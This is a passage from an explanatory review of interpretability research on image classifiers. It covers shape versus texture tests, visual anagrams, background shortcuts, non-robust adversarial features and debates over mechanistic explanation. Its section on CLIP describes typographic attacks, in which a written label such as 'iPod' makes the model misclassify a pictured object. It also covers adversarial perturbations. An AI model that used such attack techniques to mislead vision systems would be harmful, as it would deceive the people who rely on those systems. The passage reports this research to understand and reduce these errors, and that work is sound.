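| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape rather than texture, and that better training reduces their reliance on local shape. They acknowledge that the filter leaves some texture behind and that shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces. Modern training methods can also include distortions similar to shuffling, which may give those models an advantage.

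The disagreement is partly about what to call a small pattern such as an eye surrounded by fur. The basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when the pieces of the 3-by-3 grid, each about 75 pixels wide, were shuffled. This is consistent with the network adding up evidence from fairly large pieces, whether that evidence is texture or local shape.

But people kept 97% of their accuracy after the same shuffle, and they can obviously tell a scrambled dog from an intact one. A viewer who recognises a shuffled picture doesn't need the arrangement, but may still be able to use it. A better test would use pictures in which only the arrangement determines the right answer.

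### The same pieces in two arrangements

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to make pairs of pictures from the same pieces. For example, sixteen square pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. At each step of generation, the program computes one correction that makes the picture look more like a wolf and another that makes the rearranged picture look more like an elephant, then combines the two. The final set has 72 pairs from nine animal categories.

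A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly, so guessing would succeed about once in 81 pairs. If a rule only adds up the evidence from the sixteen pieces,

class score = s(piece 1) + s(piece 2) + … + s(piece 16)

then both pictures have the same scores and get the same answer. Such a rule can be right for one picture in a pair, but never for both.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs with both animals right |
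|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61.3% | 4 of 72 (6%) |
| Vision transformer trained on labelled photographs | 76.4% | 17 of 72 (24%) |
| SigLIP's vision transformer | 75.0% | 56 of 72 (78%) |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 44 of 72 (61%) |

The transformer trained on labels and the one from SigLIP have the same basic design and similar ImageNet accuracy, but very different scores on the anagrams. The best of the 86 models tested were transformers trained on captioned pictures or on pictures alone, and they scored nearly as well as people. Doshi and colleagues suggest that these training methods encourage a model to represent the whole object. But the models were also trained on different collections of images, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

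Training on stylized pictures increased the preference for shape in the conflict test but had little or no effect on the anagram scores, so a model can score higher for shape just because it has stopped using texture. When Doshi and colleagues removed the background texture from the conflict pictures, the shape scores of ordinary models rose about as much as they had with stylized training.

A model might still solve the anagrams locally, by recognising small patterns that form where two pieces meet. The BagNets' low scores are evidence against this, because their patches can straddle these borders. But BagNets may also have trouble with painted animals in general, which makes this evidence weaker. In the 2018 experiments, the 33-pixel BagNet trained on ordinary photographs had the right class among its top five answers for only 4.2% of stylized pictures, compared with 16.4% for ResNet-50.

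### Recognising a shape with the wrong contents

Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) confirm in *Semantic Apertures* that models differ greatly in how well they use shape alone. They reduced the object in each of 600 photographs, from 100 categories, to a black figure on grey, made from its outline and main internal edges. They then used each figure as a clear opening in a fogged mirror, with an unrelated scene visible through it.

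| Model | Black figure | Opening in the fogged mirror |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on stylized pictures | 21.3% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 1.6% |
| DINOv2 | 55.4% | 6.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 65.1% | 23.1% |

The ResNet-50 trained on stylized pictures strongly preferred shape when shape and texture conflicted, but it recognised fewer black silhouettes than the ordinary ResNet-50. Its preference for shape therefore didn't make it better at recognising shapes.

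On 500 selected mirror pictures, people chose the right object from ten options 69.8% of the time. Seven of the models, also given ten options, scored between 3.8% and 30.2%. The unrelated scene cannot explain all of this, because most of the loss came when the researchers added heavy fog over plain grey, which also reduced contrast, before any scene was visible. The models still responded to the arrangement, since scrambling the opening without changing its area lowered the evidence for the right class.

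DINOv2's activations also contained more information than its classifier used. Vadaei and colleagues trained probes to choose among the 100 categories. Probes trained on the black figures classified at most 12.2% of the mirror pictures correctly with any model. A probe trained on mirror pictures made from other photographs reached 36.4% with DINOv2, though the researchers caution that it may have used information other than shape.

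### Where in the network does arrangement start to matter?

In a vision transformer, only attention can combine information from different patches, so researchers can restrict attention and see what stops working. Doshi and colleagues did this with DINOv2, which divides a picture into a 16-by-16 grid of patches. In one attention block at a time, they let each patch receive information either only from patches within a distance of one or two, or only from patches further away. The class token kept full access in both cases.

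Restricting a middle block's connections to nearby patches changed the class token considerably and sharply lowered the anagram score. The same restriction had less effect in early or late blocks, and removing only the nearby connections had little or no effect in any block. The transformer trained on labels, which had a low anagram score, depended less on long-range connections.

To include networks without attention, Doshi and colleagues also compared the activations for three kinds of picture pair:

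- a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces
- a wolf and an elephant made from different pieces
- two wolves made from different pieces

In EVA-CLIP, which solved 78% of the anagrams, pictures with the same pieces had the most similar activations in early layers. Just past the middle of the network, the animal shown began to affect how similar the activations were. By the last layers, the two wolf pictures had the most similar activations, and sharing pieces made almost no difference. In ResNet-50, which solved 17%, pictures with the same pieces had the most similar activations throughout.

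The experiments roughly locate the difference in the middle layers of DINOv2, where patches need information from distant parts of the image. They don't show which parts the network compares or which arrangements it recognises as a wolf.

Researchers have found some more specific components in earlier layers. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, looked for attention heads that follow an outline from one patch to the next. They shifted a patch on the edge of a coloured blob in and out of line with its neighbours and measured how strongly the neighbours attended to it. As a control, they rotated the patch, which kept its pixels but broke the outline. In several kinds of vision transformer, certain heads attended to the patch much more strongly when the outline was continuous. Most of these heads were in the first four layers, and largely the same ones responded to blobs, open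 curves and photographs of objects.

Tartaglini and Lepori then replaced the outputs of the five most sensitive heads with their average values. Probes became less accurate at detecting whether two patches belonged to the same object, and in many cases accuracy fell more for intact shapes than for scrambled ones. This is causal evidence that the heads help group patches into objects, but the researchers measured the effect on probes, not on class scores.

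Transformers trained to fill in missing parts of pictures also have an early preference for completing ambiguous shapes as convex ones, which bulge outwards. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) traces this preference to individual attention heads. In most of the models in *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), probes for separating objects from their backgrounds also favoured convex regions and regions surrounded by another, although rules of thumb may explain some of the results.

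These findings suggest that early heads may join pieces of outline and separate the object from its surroundings before middle layers relate distant parts. Removing the early heads and measuring the anagram score could test this.

### Evidence outside the object

A list of a dog's parts may also leave out the dog's surroundings. Freiesleben cites a network that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. *Corner Cases* (2025) identifies snorkel, bobsled, volleyball and canoe as ImageNet classes with especially predictive backgrounds.

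*Noise or Signal* (2020) measures how much a classifier depends on the background by pasting objects onto new ones:

background gap = accuracy with backgrounds from the same class − accuracy with random backgrounds

Pasting can leave visible traces, but both sets of pictures contain them, so their effects should largely cancel out. If a classifier is right on 90% of the first set and 80% of the second, the gap is 10 points.

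A list of detectors might well include a unit for snow or grass, but it would not show how much weight that unit has in the decision. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, demonstrated this by changing only the weights of the last layer. They used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matches the bird.

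An invented example shows how such a network can go wrong. Let b be 1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird, and let g be 1 for a water background and −1 for land. The network outputs "water bird" if the score is positive.

| Picture | b | g | Score b + 2g | Score 2b + g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird on water | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Water bird on land | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Land bird on water | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
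| Land bird on land | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 |

Both rules use the same two correct detectors, but the first gets every bird on the wrong background wrong.

The real network, a ResNet-50, had an average accuracy of 98.1%, but only 74.9% on the worst of the four groups of pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues then trained a new last layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 92.9%, while the average fell to 94.2%. The earlier layers didn't change, so any description of their units would apply equally to both networks.

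The same method weakened the preference for texture. After the team retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on stylized pictures, the network's shape share in the conflict test rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, although its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. The earlier layers must therefore have contained information about shape that the original last layer underused. But training the whole network on stylized pictures gave a shape share of 81.4%, so the last layer accounts for only part of the preference.

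### Patterns that people don't notice

A classifier may use some evidence that people have no name for. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that photographs contain patterns that predict the class well but are almost invisible to people. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a tiny change to the picture can destroy or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are no more natural to a network than any other equally predictive feature.

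They tested this as follows:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as cat.
2. Change the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier calls the picture a cat.
3. Label the changed picture "cat", although it still looks like a dog to people.
4. Train a new network on many such pictures, then test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
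|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target class fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network was trained almost entirely on images whose labels looked wrong to people, yet it recognised many real cats. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

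The last row is the strongest evidence. If every training picture of a dog has the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs visibly look like will classify real dogs as cats. Visible features therefore lead to wrong answers, but the network still did much better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from guessing. These experiments show that the hidden patterns are enough to classify many pictures, but not how much an ordinary classifier relies on them when visible features are also available.

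Not every adversarial example works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that use predictive features from those that exploit a blind spot in one set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of the patterns are less alien than they look, because they are small details that occur together with patterns people recognise. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the philosophical question of whether people would use such features in their own categories if they could see them.

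A list of human labels would leave out such patterns, even when they determine the classification. In the dog example, suppose a faint pattern subtracts 1 from the score. The total falls from 4.5 to 3.5, and the network no longer classifies the picture as a dog, although the detectors for eyes, ears and nose respond exactly as before.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. That may be too pessimistic if many of these features are tied to recognisable details. Even when nobody can say what a feature looks like, researchers can record it as a direction in a layer and measure its effect on each class score.

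## What would it take to understand the network as a whole?

Researchers can label a unit with one method, measure its effect with another and trace some of its connections with a third. Kästner and Crook call this usual practice divide and conquer, because researchers pick whichever method suits the user and the question. They accept that it works for narrow questions. LIME, for example, approximates a classifier's behaviour near one input with a simple weighted sum, and seeing the weights helps people judge which of two classifiers is better. But Kästner and Crook argue that such results stay unconnected, so collecting more of them won't explain how all the parts work together. They compare the methods to instruments in biology, such as the EEG, which measures electrical potentials in the brain but doesn't show the brain's structure.

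One proposal is to study a trained network as biologists study an organism. Researchers split a behaviour into smaller functions (decomposition) and assign each function to a part of the network (localisation), which can be a circuit or a pattern across many units. They then rebuild the system from that description (recomposition). The tools are often the same as before, but researchers use each result to design the next experiment and have to rule out rival explanations.

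Kästner and Crook's main example is the curve circuit, which Olah's group decomposed, localised and rebuilt by hand. They say the group's research made the first five layers of InceptionV1 intelligible. But those layers are far from the class scores, so the example supports the strategy only for part of a network.

### Obstacles to a complete account

Kästner and Crook reply to several objections, beginning with scale. Nobody could examine millions of parameters one by one, but they say this isn't necessary, because patterns recur. The ten curve detectors, for instance, are roughly the same design rotated to ten different angles. Programs can also do some of the work, and a fairly abstract description may be enough for some purposes.

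However, good coverage of each layer can still mean poor coverage of the network. Suppose researchers can describe 80% of the units in each of GoogLeNet's nine modules. If a path to the class scores runs through one randomly chosen unit per module, they can describe every unit on only 0.8⁹, or 13%, of such paths. This figure is too pessimistic if the described units carry most of the signal, but researchers would need to measure that.

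People may also lack the concepts to describe what a network detects. Kästner and Crook answer that scientists regularly invent new ones, as Olah's group did with high-low frequency detectors. This answer is less convincing for the nearly invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, defends the same general strategy as Kästner and Crook but concedes that a network may use subtle features that people can't make sense of, even when experts can study how it works.

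Another possibility is that the network doesn't divide into parts with separate functions. Rabiza discusses a version of this doubt from the philosopher Creel, who argues that a map of parts isn't enough when the parts are as tiny, simple and numerous as neurons. Rabiza responds by using larger parts, such as circuits and patterns of activation. Kästner and Crook add that a network can be partly decomposable, and that only serious attempts to decompose it can show how far.

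Kästner and Crook point out that a network is much easier to study than a brain, so biologists' limited success with the brain may not count against copying their methods. Researchers know a network's architecture, training data and every weight, can run almost any experiment on it, and can design new networks to be easier to analyse. This access removes many practical obstacles, but researchers have always had it and still cannot explain how a classifier distinguishes a husky from an Eskimo dog.

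Kästner and Crook agree that the work takes a lot of resources and may be worthwhile only where mistakes are serious. They hope that findings will transfer between networks, citing Cao and Yamins's argument that systems that perform complex tasks efficiently should converge on similar functions. The visual anagrams suggest that this convergence has limits. Two vision transformers with the same basic design differed widely in how many they solved, so an account of how one network uses the arrangement of parts may not fit the other.

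### The written label that changes CLIP's answer

Kästner and Crook's clearest practical example is CLIP, which may classify a picture of an apple as a phone if someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on the apple. They say ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this. A local method could highlight the label as the region that mattered, but wouldn't explain why it outweighed the apple.

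*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports a likely reason. Some units late in the network respond to a person or object whether it is photographed, drawn or named in text. One responds to photographs and comic drawings of Spider-Man and to the word "spider". By contrast, a unit in InceptionV1 that detects people's faces does not respond significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

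The resulting errors can be extreme. For a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes a picture of a poodle covered in dollar signs. The signs activated a unit associated with finance, and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank.

Kästner and Crook take the case to show the value of understanding a system's functional organisation. But Goh and colleagues found these units by inspecting them individually, and this was enough to suspect that a written name could stand in for an object, without an account of the whole network. For each unit, they looked at feature visualizations and at the photographs and images of English words that activated it most. In a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer, they judged 76%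 interpretable and another 18% polysemantic with interpretable facets.

Even the units may not have been necessary for this prediction. According to Goh and colleagues' list of contributions, Alec Radford first observed that CLIP was learning to read. He proposed attacks with misleading text after the team found that CLIP was using text to classify images.

Descriptions of units also leave out how much each unit adds to each score, which decides the answer. Suppose that in a picture of an apple labelled "iPod", the apple adds 2 to the "apple" score and the word activates a unit that raises the "iPod" score. CLIP answers "iPod" if that unit adds 3, but "apple" if it adds only 1. The unit responds to iPods and to their written name in both cases, so we can tell from its description which error is possible but not whether it will happen.

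Żukowska and colleagues got closer to an answer by tracing the components behind the label error and steering them to reduce it. The CLIP case therefore supports combining unit descriptions with a trace of how a particular behaviour arises. It doesn't show that researchers must understand the whole network to predict or reduce such an error.

### Explaining the training instead

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that people should explain a network mainly by how it came about. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code specifies the architecture, the objective (what training rewards) and the learning rule (how training changes the weights). Students can understand all three, and engineers can adapt them to other tasks. The trained weights completely describe the resulting network, yet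 Lillicrap and Kording say nobody they know feels they grasp how such a network works.

Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty of understanding a whole network to a lack of compressibility. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. No comparably short set of rules is known for Go, and any small set leaves out many others that matter. Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of networks that recognise images.

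In one hypothetical task, each new rule settles half of the remaining cases. Another needs a million rules, and the nth rule settles a share of cases proportional to 1/n.

| Rules in the description | Each rule settles half of the rest | Shares proportional to 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 13% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 20% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 36% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 52% |

A short description works well for the first task. For the second, even a thousand correct rules leave almost half the cases unexplained.

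Lillicrap and Kording cite evidence that researchers cannot readily compress ImageNet classifiers below about 100,000 parameters, and say that people can't understand even the compressed networks. But something with many parameters can have a much shorter description. The curve circuit has around 50,000 parameters, and its discoverers described its algorithm in a few sentences.

Curves may be unusually easy to compress, though. Lillicrap and Kording give balloons as an example of knowledge that is hard to compress. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them, but no one could work out these facts from a general principle. A classifier of 1,000 narrow categories may have learned many such facts, such as what distinguishes two similar breeds of dog. Its early layers could then have a short description even if its later layers don't.

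Explaining a network by its training also leaves gaps. The same code and objective produce the score for every class, so they can't explain why one photograph gets the answer "husky" and another "Eskimo dog". Training is more helpful in the CLIP case, where, according to The Decoder, OpenAI attributed the weakness to training on both text and images. This explains why such an error could develop and gives a reason to check other models trained the same way, but it doesn't identify which components to change.

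Lillicrap and Kording leave open the possibility of understanding a trained network. They say researchers may one day find an intermediate language for describing it, and that a useful one would let people write a program that builds a powerful image recogniser without training. Building a recogniser this way would be a version of recomposition, which Kästner and Crook also value. No one has come close to doing this for a whole classifier.

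### Claims that could turn out to be false

Any account of a whole network would have to be built from claims about its parts. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos warn that intuition is a poor guide to how parts combine. For example, a list of 1,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, will almost always lie about √1,000, or 32, units from the point where all of them are zero. Intuition might place the list near that point, because each number taken separately is most likely to be near zero.

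Leavitt and Morcos therefore ask researchers to make specific claims that an experiment could disprove. They take a vague claim about feature-selective neurons and show how to strengthen it step by step. The table applies the same steps to CLIP.

| Strength | Claim about CLIP | What could disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Units that respond to objects and words are the foundation of how CLIP works | Nothing definite, because "foundation" is vague |
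| Weak | Such units exist | A search that finds none |
| Average | Removing such units reduces errors caused by written labels | Errors stay the same |
| Strong | Removing a unit reduces errors for its own word, in proportion to how strongly it responds to that word | Errors fall equally for all words, or removing a direction across many units works better |

The strong version also includes a rival hypothesis, that a direction across many units carries the information. If removing the best single unit prevented 4% of the errors and removing the direction prevented 20%, that would support the rival hypothesis. Finding a unit that responds to both an object and its name can't show which hypothesis is right.

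*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that causal and mechanistic methods come closer to this standard, and that their claims are weakly to moderately falsifiable. A properly testable claim about a fault would need a stable causal unit, predictable effects from intervening on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. Circuits for classes in image classifiers don't yet meet the first condition well, because some of their edges change with the sample of photographs.

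Leavitt and Morcos don't require an account of the whole network. A claim about one unit could be well tested even if little is known about the rest. Their standard still applies to accounts of the whole network, because a diagram of the entire network is of little use if no experiment could show that it is wrong.

### Is the network too complex to explain by its parts?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather. Such systems have huge numbers of components with many weak, nonlinear connections, and scientists usually study them at a higher level than the individual components, as meteorologists do when they forecast the weather without tracing every molecule.

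Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that an explanation can be both detailed and short. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up about a kilobyte, a billion times less. If a paragraph could explain the model, they argue, a far simpler model could probably do the same job. Shortening an explanation also means leaving out unusual cases, where dangerous failures often occur.

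The gap is much smaller for older image classifiers. GoogLeNet's 6.8 million parameters take up about 27 megabytes at four bytes each, or 27,000 times as much as the paragraph. A useful explanation could also be much longer than a paragraph, just as biologists need many books to explain a cell. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, since labels for units already predict their activations poorly on ordinary photographs.

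Hendrycks and Hiscott support this argument with a list of disappointing results from methods including feature visualization and sparse autoencoders. They don't discuss the rebuilt curve detectors, which are a better test of whether people can explain part of an image classifier in terms of smaller parts.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns of activity across many units, an approach called representation engineering. Researchers find the pattern that corresponds to a property, such as honesty in a language model, then strengthen or weaken it without working out how each unit contributes. Hendrycks and Hiscott support this approach by noting that models often keep most of their behaviour when someone removes entire layers. In image classifiers, this depends on the architecture, since Veit and colleagues found that residual networks still work after such removals but VGG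 does not.

Part of the dispute is about what to call mechanistic. Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as a way of studying a network's functional organisation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the charge that the field is reductionist. They point out that biologists study mechanisms in ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and that no level is more real than the others. A pattern across many units can belong to a mechanism just as a single unit can.

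Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to put less effort into tracing small parts of the network. A broader definition of "mechanism" is not an argument against that, so the practical disagreement remains.

### Does a network have one correct description?

Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has one true set of parts. They recommend choosing a decomposition by how well it helps people understand the network, predict its behavior and intervene on it for a given purpose. Someone who wants to reduce label errors in CLIP might need a circuit of attention heads, while someone studying how a network detects curves might need individual weights.

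Different levels of description can be true together, but descriptions of the same level can also conflict. Take two networks that measure the difference between neighbouring pixels a and b:

first network: ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

second network: max(a, b) − min(a, b)

The two networks always give the same output for the same input, so testing inputs and outputs can't tell them apart. "Edge detector" correctly describes both at a high level. An ablation can distinguish them. At a = 1 and b = 1, both units in the first network output 0, so removing either changes nothing. In the second network, both units output 1, and removing the one that computes the minimum changes the result from 0 to 1.

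Evidence from inside a network can also fit more than one explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes attempts to explain small networks, far simpler than an image classifier, that were trained on group operations, a type of calculation from abstract algebra. One team proposed an algorithm in 2023. A second team called that explanation incomplete in 2024 and proposed an alternative. In 2025 a third team found both incomplete and proposed a broader account that covered them. The survey recommends treating such explanations as the best available, not as definitive.

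Similar problems arise when researchers use networks to explain how people recognise objects. They often compare a network with the brain using representational similarity analysis. For each system, they calculate how much its responses to each pair of pictures differ, then check whether the same pairs produce similar responses in both. Grujičić (2024) argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that this method can't establish that a network works the way the brain does. Different measures of similarity pick out different mechanisms, and the method doesn't determine which of them matters for recognition.

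Suppose two units respond to a husky with (1, 0), a wolf with (3, 0) and a car with (0, 1).

| Pair | Straight-line distance | 1 − cosine of the angle |
|---|---|---|
| Husky and wolf | 2.0 | 0 |
| Husky and car | 1.4 | 1 |
| Wolf and car | 3.2 | 1 |

The husky is closer to the car than to the wolf when measured by distance, but identical to the wolf when measured by angle. If the brain responds similarly to the two animals, the network resembles the brain only when measured by angle.

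*Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021) takes a more favourable view, arguing that network models can contribute to mechanistic explanations of the brain. It adds that studying what a system was optimised for can help explain why it is built as it is, which is close to Lillicrap and Kording's approach. But using a network to explain human vision is different from explaining the network itself. People would still need to explain a classifier that worked exactly like the brain, and they might fully explain one that worked quite differently.

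### What would count as success?

The two sides often disagree because they have different goals. The table shows what each would accept as success.

| Position | Main criterion | Closest result in image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Kästner and Crook | Predicting and controlling behaviour in new situations, based on how the parts are organised | The curve circuit, for part of one network |
| Lillicrap and Kording | A description compact enough to build the network without training | The hand-built curve detectors |
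| Leavitt and Morcos | Specific predictions that could fail, with a rival hypothesis and a baseline | Ablations of units and groups of units |
| AI Frontiers | Reliable control through patterns across many units | Steering that reduces CLIP's label errors |
| Williams and colleagues | Whatever best supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand | Depends on the purpose |

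*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a similar split between pragmatic researchers, who judge a method by how well it performs a practical task, and ambitious ones, who aim for a complete account. The ambitious researchers look for descriptions that let someone predict a feature's activations, and for circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. They propose starting with loose measures and adopting stricter ones as methods improve. The survey notes that some people consider complete understanding impractical, and that partial understanding combined with other safeguards may be enough for many uses. It also says large-scale studies of superposition and circuits in modern convolutional networks remain limited.

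Meeting one criterion doesn't guarantee meeting another. A second network trained to copy a classifier could predict its answers almost perfectly without explaining any of them, so correct predictions are evidence of understanding only when people make them from a description of the classifier. People can also control a network without understanding much about it. Kirichenko and colleagues made their bird classifier rely less on backgrounds by retraining its last layer, and they didn't have to know what any unit detected.

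Reconstruction is less likely to succeed by accident, but a rebuilt network may still differ internally from the original, just as the two pixel-difference networks differ from each other. To support an account of the whole network, researchers would need to compare the original and the rebuilt version on ordinary photographs and check that removing corresponding parts has the same effect in both. They would also need to say how much of the network the description covers. The survey recommends stating which behaviours, features or computations a study examined, because "no such circuit among the highest-scoring tenth of connections" is a much weaker claim than "no such circuit".

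It is also hard to tell when an attempt to break a network into parts has failed. Kästner and Crook say that only research can show how decomposable a network is, but they don't say what result would show that it isn't decomposable. If one set of parts doesn't work, a researcher can always propose larger or more distributed ones. One possible test is to set a standard in advance, such as keeping every class score within 1% of its original value, and count the parts needed to meet it. If every reasonable way of dividing the network needed 90% of its parts for each class, describing the parts separately would simplify very little.
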